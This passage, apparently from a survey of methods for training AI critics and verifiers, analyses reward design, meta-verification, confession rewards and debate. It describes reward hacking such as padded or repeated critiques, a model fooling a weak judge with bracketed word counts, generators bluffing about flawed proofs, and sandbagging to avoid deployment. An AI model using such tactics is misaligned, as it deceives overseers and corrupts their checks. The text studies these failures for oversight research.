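Later work has moved from human ratings of each critique to rewards that a program or another model can compute. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that critique two answers and then name the better one. Such a model usually gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human preference and 0 if it doesn't. Because there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. In one example, a model chose the right answer about the French Revolution for its structure and called both answers factually correct, while the human critic had pointed to historical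 errors in the rejected answer.

Models often chose the right answer but gave a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B model trained with the usual reward. These are older models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the critiques, including its own, by comparing each with one written by a person, so a valid point that the person hadn't made could count as a flaw. Even so, rewarding only the choice reinforces many critiques that people would not accept.

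Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for agreeing with human critiques. They first used recall, the share of the human critic's points that also appear in the model's critique. This led the model to produce far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose, but its choices on separate test sets got worse. A recall reward has no penalty for false alarms, as in the top row of the table above.

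Before training, recall had looked like the best measure. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled by hand, one version of recall distinguished sound critiques from flawed ones 94% of the time, more often than any other measure they tried. But the models that wrote those critiques had not yet trained on recall, so they had no reason to pad their lists. A test on existing critiques shows how well a measure describes them, but it gives little evidence of how critics will behave once they are rewarded for scoring well on that measure.

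The researchers then switched to F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model extracts the core points from both critiques, leaving out nitpicks, and calculates the overlap. The critic gets 0 points for choosing the wrong answer and 1 for the right one. If it chooses correctly and its F1 score exceeds 0.5, it also gets a bonus of up to 1 point. It loses 1 point for an invalid format.

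This limits padding but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the human critic made two points. An AI critic that makes both and adds three false ones has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.57. It still gets the full bonus, and would lose it only if it added a fourth false point.

After longer training, the critic also learned to raise its score by repeating identical criticisms. Its critiques became excessively long, and its reward for overlap rose while its choices got worse. Repetition can raise the score if the scoring model counts every copy as a match. For example, a critic that makes one of the human's two points and three false ones has an F1 of 0.33. If it states the correct point five times, five of its eight claims match, and F1 rises to 0.56. Wang and colleagues fixed this by instructing the scoring model to check first for repeated arguments. Developers who pay people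 per underlying defect rather than per report close the same loophole.

The final version improved the critic somewhat. Wang and colleagues report that their 7B model averaged 64.8% accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% without the overlap reward. But the seven scores they list average only 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two percentage points than three. The benefit was clearer when they used each critic to train a generator. AI judges preferred answers from the generator trained with the overlap-rewarded critic 52% of the time, preferred the other generator's answers 39% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

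Withholding the bonus after a wrong choice also helped. Without this rule, the overlap reward stagnated or fell late in training, and accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.8%. Human critiques are expensive, and giving the bonus only for the data that had them worked worse than giving no bonus. The final version used a second model to estimate the bonus for the rest of the data.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

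Mathematics problems have known answers, so a developer can reward a critic for correctly judging whether a solution is right. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained critics that analyze a solution step by step and end with "True" or "False". The reward depended only on that last word. About 75% of the solutions in one training set were wrong, and the critic trained on it quickly began to label nearly every solution "False".

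In the earlier case, an evaluator approves every program because only 5% have a flaw. Here 75% of the solutions are wrong, so a critic that always answers "False" is right 75% of the time. A critic that catches 70% of wrong solutions and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones is far more useful, but it's right only 72.5% of the time. If half the solutions were wrong, the useful critic would be right 75% of the time and the critic that always answers "False" would be right 50% of the time.

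Training can make the critic favour "False" before it learns anything about mathematics. Suppose the critic starts by answering at random, and the algorithm compares several of its judgements of the same solution. In three out of four cases, the "False" judgements receive more reward than the others, so the update makes "False" more likely in general. With balanced data, the updates towards "True" and "False" cancel out, and the critic can improve only by telling right solutions from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by sampling right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. Tripling the reward for correctly accepting a right solution should have a similar effect.

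A critic trained on balanced data can still be imprecise where flaws are rare. The useful critic in this example has a precision of 78% on balanced data, but only 16% if one solution in twenty is wrong. Yang and colleagues have their critic judge each solution 16 times and use the share of "True" verdicts as a score, so a developer can still adjust the threshold after training.

The opposite bias can arise when a model judges its own work. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and assess each step as it went. After learning from example critiques, the model accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the critique if its verdict on the final answer was right.

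| Training | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict reward | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with the verdict reward | 89.8% | 42.6% |

Here the verdict reward worked against the bias, even though most answers were correct. If 29% of answers are wrong, the average in the last row, a critic with those rates is right about 76% of the time, while one that accepted every answer would be right 71% of the time. This narrow margin could disappear as the model solves more problems correctly.

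Xu and colleagues summarize the two columns with their harmonic mean, which rose from 20% to 56%. It is zero for a critic that accepts everything or rejects everything. They also report no sign of reward hacking, partly because the critic flagged 21% of answers rather than giving every answer the same verdict. That argument is weak on its own, since a critic flagging answers at random could also reach 21%. The average also hides large differences. On Minerva, one of the five test sets, the critic flagged 18% of the answers, although 57% were wrong. The rise in wrong answers caught is better evidence that the critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, although it comes from a single training run.

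A verdict reward also puts almost no constraint on the written critique. Yang and colleagues created their example critiques by showing a model the correct solution, and kept only those that ended in the right verdict. People checked two samples of 30 and found that 77% and 80% of the critiques were accurate. So about one in five gave wrong reasons for a right verdict, even though the model had seen the solution. Such errors are the reason for meta-verification, which adds a second check of the reported flaws themselves.

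### Critics for training and critics for programmers

How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on who or what receives the critique. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. They want it to show findings that maximize

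$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that catching the bug avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ the cost of a person checking the claim, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ the further damage if the claim is wrong. A finding is worth showing if its probability of being correct exceeds

$$\frac{C_{\text{verification}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

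Suppose a bug would cost \$60, checking a claim takes \$6 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm costs another \$12 because the programmer then trusts the tool less. The threshold is then 25%, so the critic with five suspicions should report three. For a bug that would cost \$1,000, even a 2% suspicion is worth reporting. A spelling mistake in a comment that would cost \$3 is never worth reporting, even if the critic is certain, because checking it costs more than fixing it saves. With a flat penalty for false alarms, the threshold would be the same for all three flaws, so a reward for this kind of reviewer has to include severity.

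When the critique feeds into training, no programmer has to read it. If checking is free and a false alarm does only \$3 of damage, the threshold for reporting the \$60 bug falls below 5%, and all five suspicions are worth reporting. Trębacz and colleagues accordingly prioritize recall for checks during training and precision for the deployed reviewer. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended.

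Egashira and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones, which supports this choice. But false alarms do little harm in training only if they are fairly random. If a critic always complains about missing input checks, for example, the generator will learn to add them everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator that over-optimizes for such a reward may become overly cautious or stylized, and conclude that using one verifier for both purposes risks failure in both.

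The deployed reviewer was designed to give up some recall, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Users can tell it to report only critical problems it is certain about, to share as many findings as possible, or something in between. Letting the reviewer explore the whole code base and run code helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a critic that can test a suspicion doesn't have to choose between guessing and staying silent.

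More computation had a similar effect, mostly reducing false alarms. The reviewer already found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used. The test contained only problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so finding new ones didn't count. When the budget was cut, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

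OpenAI's figures from actual use are harder to interpret. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% for code written by people. If each Codex pull request that drew comments received just one, 100 pull requests would produce about 17 comments that led to a change and 19 that didn't. That seems a tolerable burden for programmers, but the share of comments that lead to changes doesn't measure precision, because an author may ignore a real bug or change harmless code because that is quicker than arguing. Using this share as a training reward would favor comments that are easy to act on over reports of deep problems that take days to fix.

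Usage data are also a poor measure of recall, because programmers rarely respond to a bug nobody has pointed out. Trębacz and colleagues say that code at OpenAI now needs fewer bug fixes after merging, but give no numbers. They also consider over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. A reviewer tuned for precision makes this mistake more harmful, because it doesn't report some possible problems it can't confirm.

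## Checking a critic's claims and rewarding admitted flaws

Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts also reinforces correct verdicts that it reached for false reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had annotated. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% for reasons that agreed with the experts' annotations. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

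### A second model checks the claimed flaws

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy called meta-verification, in which a second model checks the flaws that the first one reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model that writes and judges mathematical proofs.

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them with a language model, and had experts score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then trained a critic, which it calls a verifier, to describe a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score. The first version of the reward was

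$$R_{\text{format}}\times\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. The flaws themselves don't affect this reward, so a verifier could invent all of them and still earn full marks.

Experts therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. An analysis gets 1 if all the flaws it reports are real, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 if none are. It also drops to 0.5 if its score doesn't follow from the flaws it lists. The new reward multiplies the old one by this grade, $R_{\text{meta}}$. For a proof that the expert scored 0, the two versions compare as follows:

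| Verifier's output | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, one real fatal flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, one real fatal flaw and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, only invented flaws | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, no flaws reported | 0 | 0 |

With the new reward, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The share of bad analyses would have fallen from 15% to 4% if every bad analysis had contained only invented flaws, or from 30% to 8% if every one had mixed real and invented flaws. But the grades come from the meta-verifier, and its grades were also part of the training reward. Some of the rise could have come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, without inventing fewer flaws.

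The new reward is also silent on missed flaws. Under DeepSeek's instructions, the meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no flaws, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Approving a proof therefore carries no risk of a bad grade, which could make an unsure verifier more lenient. Suppose it believes that a proof is fatally flawed with probability $x$ and otherwise correct. Approving earns $1-x$ on average. Reporting a flaw earns $xm$, where $m$ is the average grade of its claims when the proof really is flawed. Reporting is better only if

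$$x>\frac{1}{1+m}$$

This threshold is 50% for a verifier that always identifies the flaw correctly, but 67% if $m$ is 0.5. The verifier's unchanged accuracy suggests that any such shift was small, although fewer false alarms could have offset extra missed flaws.

Once a verifier has found one fatal flaw, it has no incentive to mention a second, less certain one. The reward stays at 1 if the second claim is right and falls to 0.5 if it's wrong. The recall reward in the previous section had the opposite effect, leading a critic to pad its list. One fatal flaw is enough to score a proof, but a generator needs a full list of flaws to repair it.

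Kong and colleagues give their meta-verifier the expert's own annotations, so it can mark an analysis down for missing a flaw. Its grades agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time. This method needs an expert annotation for every proof, while DeepSeek's version can check claims about proofs that no expert has read.

### Labeling proofs without people

DeepSeek used this advantage to label new proofs automatically:

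1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports flaws, the model makes $m$ separate checks of those flaws. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

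This procedure completely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

The procedure is much better at removing invented flaws than at finding hidden ones. Suppose a single check wrongly confirms an invented flaw 20% of the time. If the checks err independently, a majority of five does so only 6% of the time. Now suppose a proof has a real flaw that one analysis in twenty finds. Sixteen analyses all miss it 44% of the time, and the proof then gets a 1 unless some other flaw turns up. With 64 analyses, this happens only 4% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, more analyses don't help, and the next verifier is trained on a perfect score for a flawed proof.

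Human graders did check the final results. The model solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition. In these tests, it kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 verification attempts or it had completed 16 rounds. The human-graded results are better evidence of the verifier's usefulness than the meta-verifier's grades are, but they don't show how much the meta-check contributed.

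### Why a stated flaw is easier to check

A checker has to follow all of a 50-page proof to confirm that it is valid, but may need only a few lines to confirm that step 12 divides by zero. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the term "witness" for evidence that establishes an error and that a checker can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. Examples include a counterexample to a lemma and a failing test.

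If a sound checker confirms a witness to a flaw, the answer is wrong, but an answer with no known witness may still be wrong because the search could have missed one.

Some flaws have no witness. Marro and colleagues mention subjective evaluation, such as a complaint that an essay is dull, and claims that something exists when the proof gives no way to construct it. They also allow critics to object that an answer skips a crucial step, which is harder to settle than a wrong calculation because a step may be obvious to an expert but not to a beginner.

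It can also be easy to confirm a flaw but hard to judge how serious it is. A checker can confirm that a sign is wrong in line 3 without establishing whether the rest of the proof depends on it. Kong and colleagues had their experts annotate whole proofs because the first error is often a slip that is easy to fix, while a later one invalidates the argument. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge whether the reported flaws justify the score, so it can't always rely on a short excerpt.

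### When a bluff earns more than an admission

DeepSeek also wanted the generator to report flaws in its own proofs. Before training, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors in it. DeepSeek had it write a proof followed by an assessment in the same format as the verifier's. If the format is right, the reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)R_{\text{meta}}$$

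where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the grade for its assessment.

Suppose that the generator has written a fatally flawed proof and knows it. It can bluff by claiming that the proof is complete, or it can admit the flaw and give itself a 0. If the meta-check accepts every assessment that matches the verifier's score, the rewards are:

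| | Verifier passes the proof | Verifier fails the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 1 | 0 |
| Admission | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Let $v$ be the probability that the verifier passes this proof. A bluff earns $v$ on average, and an admission earns $0.76v+0.24(1-v)$. The bluff's advantage is

$$0.24\,(2v-1)$$

which is positive when $v$ is above one half. At $v$ = 20%, a bluff earns 0.20 and an admission 0.34. At 60%, the bluff earns 0.60 and the admission 0.55. A larger weight on the self-assessment raises the stakes but leaves the threshold at one half, because the generator earns that weight by agreeing with the verifier, whether or not the verifier is right.

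The threshold is lower when the meta-check sometimes rejects honest admissions. An assessment that bluffs lists no flaws, so it passes automatically, while the meta-check examines every flaw listed in an admission. If honest admissions get an average grade of $m$, bluffing earns more reward than admitting flaws once $v$ exceeds $m/(1+m)$, which is one third when $m$ = 0.5.

In tests by Kong and colleagues, four of the eleven models accepted more than half of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. Training with any of those four as the verifier would reward bluffing on proofs like these, though the researchers had chosen proofs that were hard to judge. Even a verifier that accepts only 20% of flawed proofs overall may accept nearly every proof with one particular kind of flaw, and a generator can learn to bluff about that kind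 and admit the others.

Repeated verification can lower $v$. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if eight separate verification passes all accept it. If each pass accepted a flawed proof 60% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would accept it only 1.7% of the time. But if each pass accepted a correct proof 95% of the time, requiring all eight to accept would reject a third of correct proofs. Repetition also doesn't lower $v$ when all eight passes miss a flaw for the same reason.

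On very hard problems, the reward can also favor a glaringly wrong proof over the generator's best attempt. Suppose the best attempt has a 20% chance of passing, and the generator can't identify what might be wrong with it. Claiming success gets an average reward of 0.20, while submitting a proof with a glaring error and pointing it out gets 0.24. In practice, partial credit probably makes the second strategy less attractive, since a proof with a small gap that the generator admits gets 0.62. The risk would grow if the self-assessment had a larger weight.

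### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a design that keeps the reward for a model's answer separate from the reward for admitting its flaws. The model first answers as usual. It then receives a message requesting a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. That score is used to train only the confession, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for its answer.

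*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding confessions could work even with a judge that the model can fool. In its example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick is rewarded more often. When the model is then asked to confess, denying the trick might also succeed 50% of the time, but admitting it succeeds more often because the model can show the judge what it did. In general, confessing is the better strategy if the judge rewards honest admissions more often than it accepts false denials.

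That condition is easier to meet than the one in DeepSeek's design. If the verifier passes a flawed proof 60% of the time, an admission matches its score only 40% of the time, however clearly the generator explains the flaw. A confession judge that missed the same flaw can still recognize it once the model points it out. Because the rewards are separate, the model gains nothing by planting an obvious flaw in its answer to confess it.

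OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number in brackets after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. The judge became less accurate about the answers during training, but the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

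OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, not just of violations. If so, a model that broke its instructions in 20% of answers, for instance, would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

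Most of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore much better at revealing deliberate shortcuts than undetected bugs. For example, a generator won't confess to a bug in its median function if it has judged the function correct. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the listed instructions without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

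Their follow-up, published in January 2026, compares a newer model before and after confession training. Training made the model much more likely to say that its misbehavior had broken an instruction, and changed little when it had behaved well. However, confessions seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of these cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say why. The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor that looks for signs of specific influences on the model. In many cases this monitor did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though some of these tests were not about wrongdoing.

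Under this design, a developer can use confessions to find tasks or tests that need fixing, but punishing the model directly for confessing would undermine the method. Suppose that an accepted confession earns 1 point, and that the judge accepts 95% of honest admissions and 60% of false denials. Admitting a violation then earns 0.35 points more on average than denying it. If the developer deducts more than 0.35 points from the main reward for each admitted violation, and lets that deduction influence what the model confesses, denial becomes the better choice.

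### Rewarding critiques that lead to a better answer

Another way to reward a critic is to score the generator's revised output instead of checking the critic's claims. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for code this way in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. The generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. On a set of hard contest problems, the generator alone solved 7.9%. One round of criticism from the trained critic raised this to 11.8%, and three rounds raised it to 15.2%. Criticism from the same model without this training raised it only to 8.4%.

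No one has to confirm any flaw in this scheme, but the reward for reporting one depends on whether the generator can fix it. Suppose that the critic thinks an answer is wrong with probability $w$. If it objects, the generator repairs a wrong answer with probability $a$ and spoils a correct one with probability $b$. If it approves, the answer stays as it is. Objecting raises the expected reward when

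$$wa>(1-w)\,b$$

With $a$ = 20% and $b$ = 30%, the critic should object only if it is more than 60% sure that the answer is wrong. If $a$ is zero, it should never object. If a proof's whole approach must fail and the generator knows no other approach, the critic gets no reward for correctly reporting this. Xie and colleagues note that problems that are too hard give no training signal, because every revision fails and all critiques get the same reward. But a flaw the generator can't fix may be the most important one to hear about for someone deciding whether to rely on the answer.

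Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, observed the resulting caution in critics for mathematics problems. When they rewarded a correct revision, the critic learned to protect correct answers but became little better at getting wrong ones fixed. Rewarding the improvement over the original answer had the same effect, as expected, because the critique can't change how good the original was. They also tried a reward of 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a correct one correct. In the example above, this lowers the threshold for objecting from 60% to 23%. The critic did become too aggressive, and the generator changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

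They therefore trained the critic first on whether its verdict was right, and then on a mixture of the revision reward and the verdict reward. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a 3B critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, compared with 69.3% for a critic trained with Xie and colleagues' method. The gap in the accuracy of the revised answers was smaller, at 48.6% compared with 46.1%. The critic earns the verdict reward for rejecting a wrong answer even if nobody can fix it, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the critic correctly explains what is wrong. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) again drops the separate verdict stage, and uses only the final outcome of a task to train a critic that advises an agent during the task.

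Revision rewards can also reinforce false claims. If a critic invents a bug and the generator finds a real one while looking for it, the critic still gets full reward. A critique with no useful content may also improve the output, because it gives the generator a second try. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) separates these effects by comparing revisions made with the critique written for that text, with a critique of another text, with one generic critique used for every text, and with no critique.

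*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reports a similar comparison. A small model criticized a larger one's answers, and the researchers measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On a test of following instructions, the rate was 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% when each answer got its own critique. When all 16 answers to a question shared one randomly chosen critique, the rate was still 88.5%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the critique describing flaws in that particular answer. On difficult science questions, it mattered more that each answer got its own critique. The rate was 83.8% without critiques, 90.4% with individual critiques and 87.4% with a shared one.

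Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a second check for relevance and usefulness. This check is a mild form of meta-verification and should filter out some of the lucky critiques. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. On instruction following, it rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. The method needs known answers or automatic checks to select critiques, so the results don't yet show how a weak critic could supervise a stronger model when nobody can tell whether the revision is correct.

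### Who checks the checker

A meta-verifier can also be wrong, and so can any model that checks it, but a few layers of checking may be enough for invented flaws. Suppose that 30% of a critic's claims are false, and that a checker rejects 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. About 8% of the remaining claims are false. A second checker with the same error rates lowers this to about 2% if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but leaves it at about 8% if it's a copy that makes the same mistakes.

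Adding checkers doesn't recover real flaws that the critic missed, because each checker examines only what the critic reported. Each one also discards a few of the real flaws the critic did report.

It is also hard to make a checker independent of the model it checks. DeepSeek's final verifier does its own meta-verification, and the generator starts from the verifier's weights, so the model that writes a proof, the one that judges it and the one that checks the judgment probably share many blind spots. A different kind of checker might share fewer. Rule-based checkers and AI judges tend to err in opposite directions, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) also reports.

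The chain of checks can end with a test or a formal proof instead of a model's opinion. Running a program shows whether it passes a test, although someone has to confirm that the test checks for the right thing. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the only thing left to check is whether the formal statement means what the author intended.

People can also serve as the last check if they judge only narrow claims. In the system by Marro and colleagues, a panel of AI judges votes on each alleged error, and people decide only when the panel disagrees. If the people can't decide either, the system drops the case from the results. The rankings of the tested models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people, which suggests that such claims are fairly easy to settle. But if all the AI judges make the same mistake, their vote is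 unanimous and no person reviews it.

A developer therefore also needs experts to search some of the outputs that every model approved. If the experts examine 100 randomly chosen proofs with an automatic score of 1 and find no flaws, the share of wrong labels among such proofs is probably below 3%. To conclude that it is probably below 1%, they would have to examine about 300 and again find no flaws. These limits hold only if the experts would have found any flaws present.

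## Training a critic against the model it criticises

A developer can also give the critic and the generator opposing rewards, so that the critic gains whatever the generator loses. This is the idea behind debate, in which two AI models argue in front of a judge and training rewards each for winning. In the version most relevant to finding flaws, the generator proposes an answer, the critic argues against it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. If the generator's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$. The developer needs no answer key, planted flaws or meta-verifier, because the judge's verdict determines both rewards.

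### Why an opponent might expose flaws

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They assumed that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. For a critic, this means that a real flaw is easier to defend than an invented one.

Debate can also settle a long argument without the judge reading all of it. Suppose a claim follows from two subclaims, each of these from two more, and so on for 20 levels. There are about a million claims at the bottom, far too many to check. In a debate, the critic picks a subclaim that it says is false, the generator splits that subclaim into two, and the critic picks again. After 20 choices, the judge checks a single claim. Every false claim above the bottom level has at least one false subclaim, so if the original claim is false, a critic that always picks a false subclaim leads the judge to an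 error. If the original claim is true and the generator uses only true subclaims, every path ends in a true claim.

For the median function, the generator might claim that the program works for odd-length lists and for even-length lists. The critic picks the second claim and then the list 1, 2, 3, 4, so the judge only has to run the program once, on that list.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the formal result that perfect play lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play is demanding because the critic has to know which subclaim is false.

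A simple model shows what happens when the critic and the judge make mistakes. Suppose the judge rejects an answer with probability $a$ if the critic has found a real flaw and $b$ if it has invented one, and accepts the answer if the critic concedes. A critic that finds nothing then does best to invent something. As before, $q$ is the prevalence of flaws and $d$ the chance that a search finds one. A correct answer earns the generator $1-b$ on average, and a flawed answer earns less by

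$$d\,(a-b)$$

Searching for a real flaw, instead of inventing one straight away, raises the critic's average reward by $qd(a-b)$.

Both incentives therefore depend on how much more often the judge believes a real flaw than an invented one. With $d$ = 60%, $a$ = 90% and $b$ = 10%, a flawed answer lowers the generator's expected reward by 0.48. If the critic gets better at inventing convincing flaws and $b$ rises to 50%, the judge rejects half of all correct answers, but a flawed answer still lowers the generator's expected reward by 0.24, so the generator can keep improving. If the critic wins almost every debate, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 100% and neither side gains much by being right.

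The critic's incentive to search also shrinks as the generator improves, as in the inspection game. When 5% of outputs are flawed and the first judge is used, searching adds only 0.024 to the critic's reward. The critic faces no penalty for false alarms. It gets the same reward for a failed bluff as for conceding, so only a skeptical judge can remove the incentive to bluff.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

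The main theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest generator can build an argument whose flaw is easy to create but extremely hard to find. For example, it could make a simple arithmetic claim depend on subclaims about whether enormous numbers are prime. Guan and Hou trace this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, to work by Barnes in 2020.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the critic can't tell which. If it can attack only one step, it picks a true one 99% of the time and loses. An honest argument with 100 true steps looks the same to the judge. If the judge accepts arguments that survive a challenge, it accepts nearly all of the dishonest ones. If it distrusts long arguments, honest generators lose too.

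Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a reply. The generator, here called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of attacking one of them. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

The estimator can therefore give an argument a low probability without locating the flaw. If it gives each step of a 100-step argument a 99% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%. The prover gains little by defending a true step, because the 99% estimate was nearly right.

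But an estimator that can't tell the two arguments apart would also give the honest one 37%. The theory therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion, and an honest prover has to find one. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because raising every step from 99% to 100% raises the conclusion from 37% to 100%. The theory also assumes that the prover can break its claim into pieces simple enough to check, and that the estimator responds optimally to the prover's strategy.

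Guan and Hou trained models to play this game and report that the models ended up either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or producing uninformative debates. Both sides started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models decided whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator learned to minimize its squared error, as under the quadratic scoring rule, and the prover earned reward for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. Guan and Hou conclude that training can't necessarily reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty, and that the models' small size is not the only reason for the failure.

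The first conclusion is plausible, since training can also fail to reach the equilibrium of a much simpler inspection game. But the experiment is weak evidence about larger models. Before training, the estimator sometimes didn't even give a valid probability, and a model this small may be unable to split a question about a long story into useful subclaims. The questions also don't seem to need the very hard subclaims that prover-estimator debate is meant to handle.

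### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the simpler game between a generator and a critic on much more capable models. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The problems had known answers and resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students. The researchers used the answers to measure results, but used them as rewards in only one comparison run.

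The same model played the generator and the critic, with different prompts, and could reason privately in both roles. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times independently, and $r$ was the share of votes for the generator. With six votes out of eight, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the judge accepts an answer half the time, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.18, so repeated voting makes the reward less noisy.

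The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

Without a critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra percentage points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

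They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a judge that does better than chance, it equals

$$\sqrt{(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{wrong}})\,(C_{\text{accepted}}-C_{\text{rejected}})}$$

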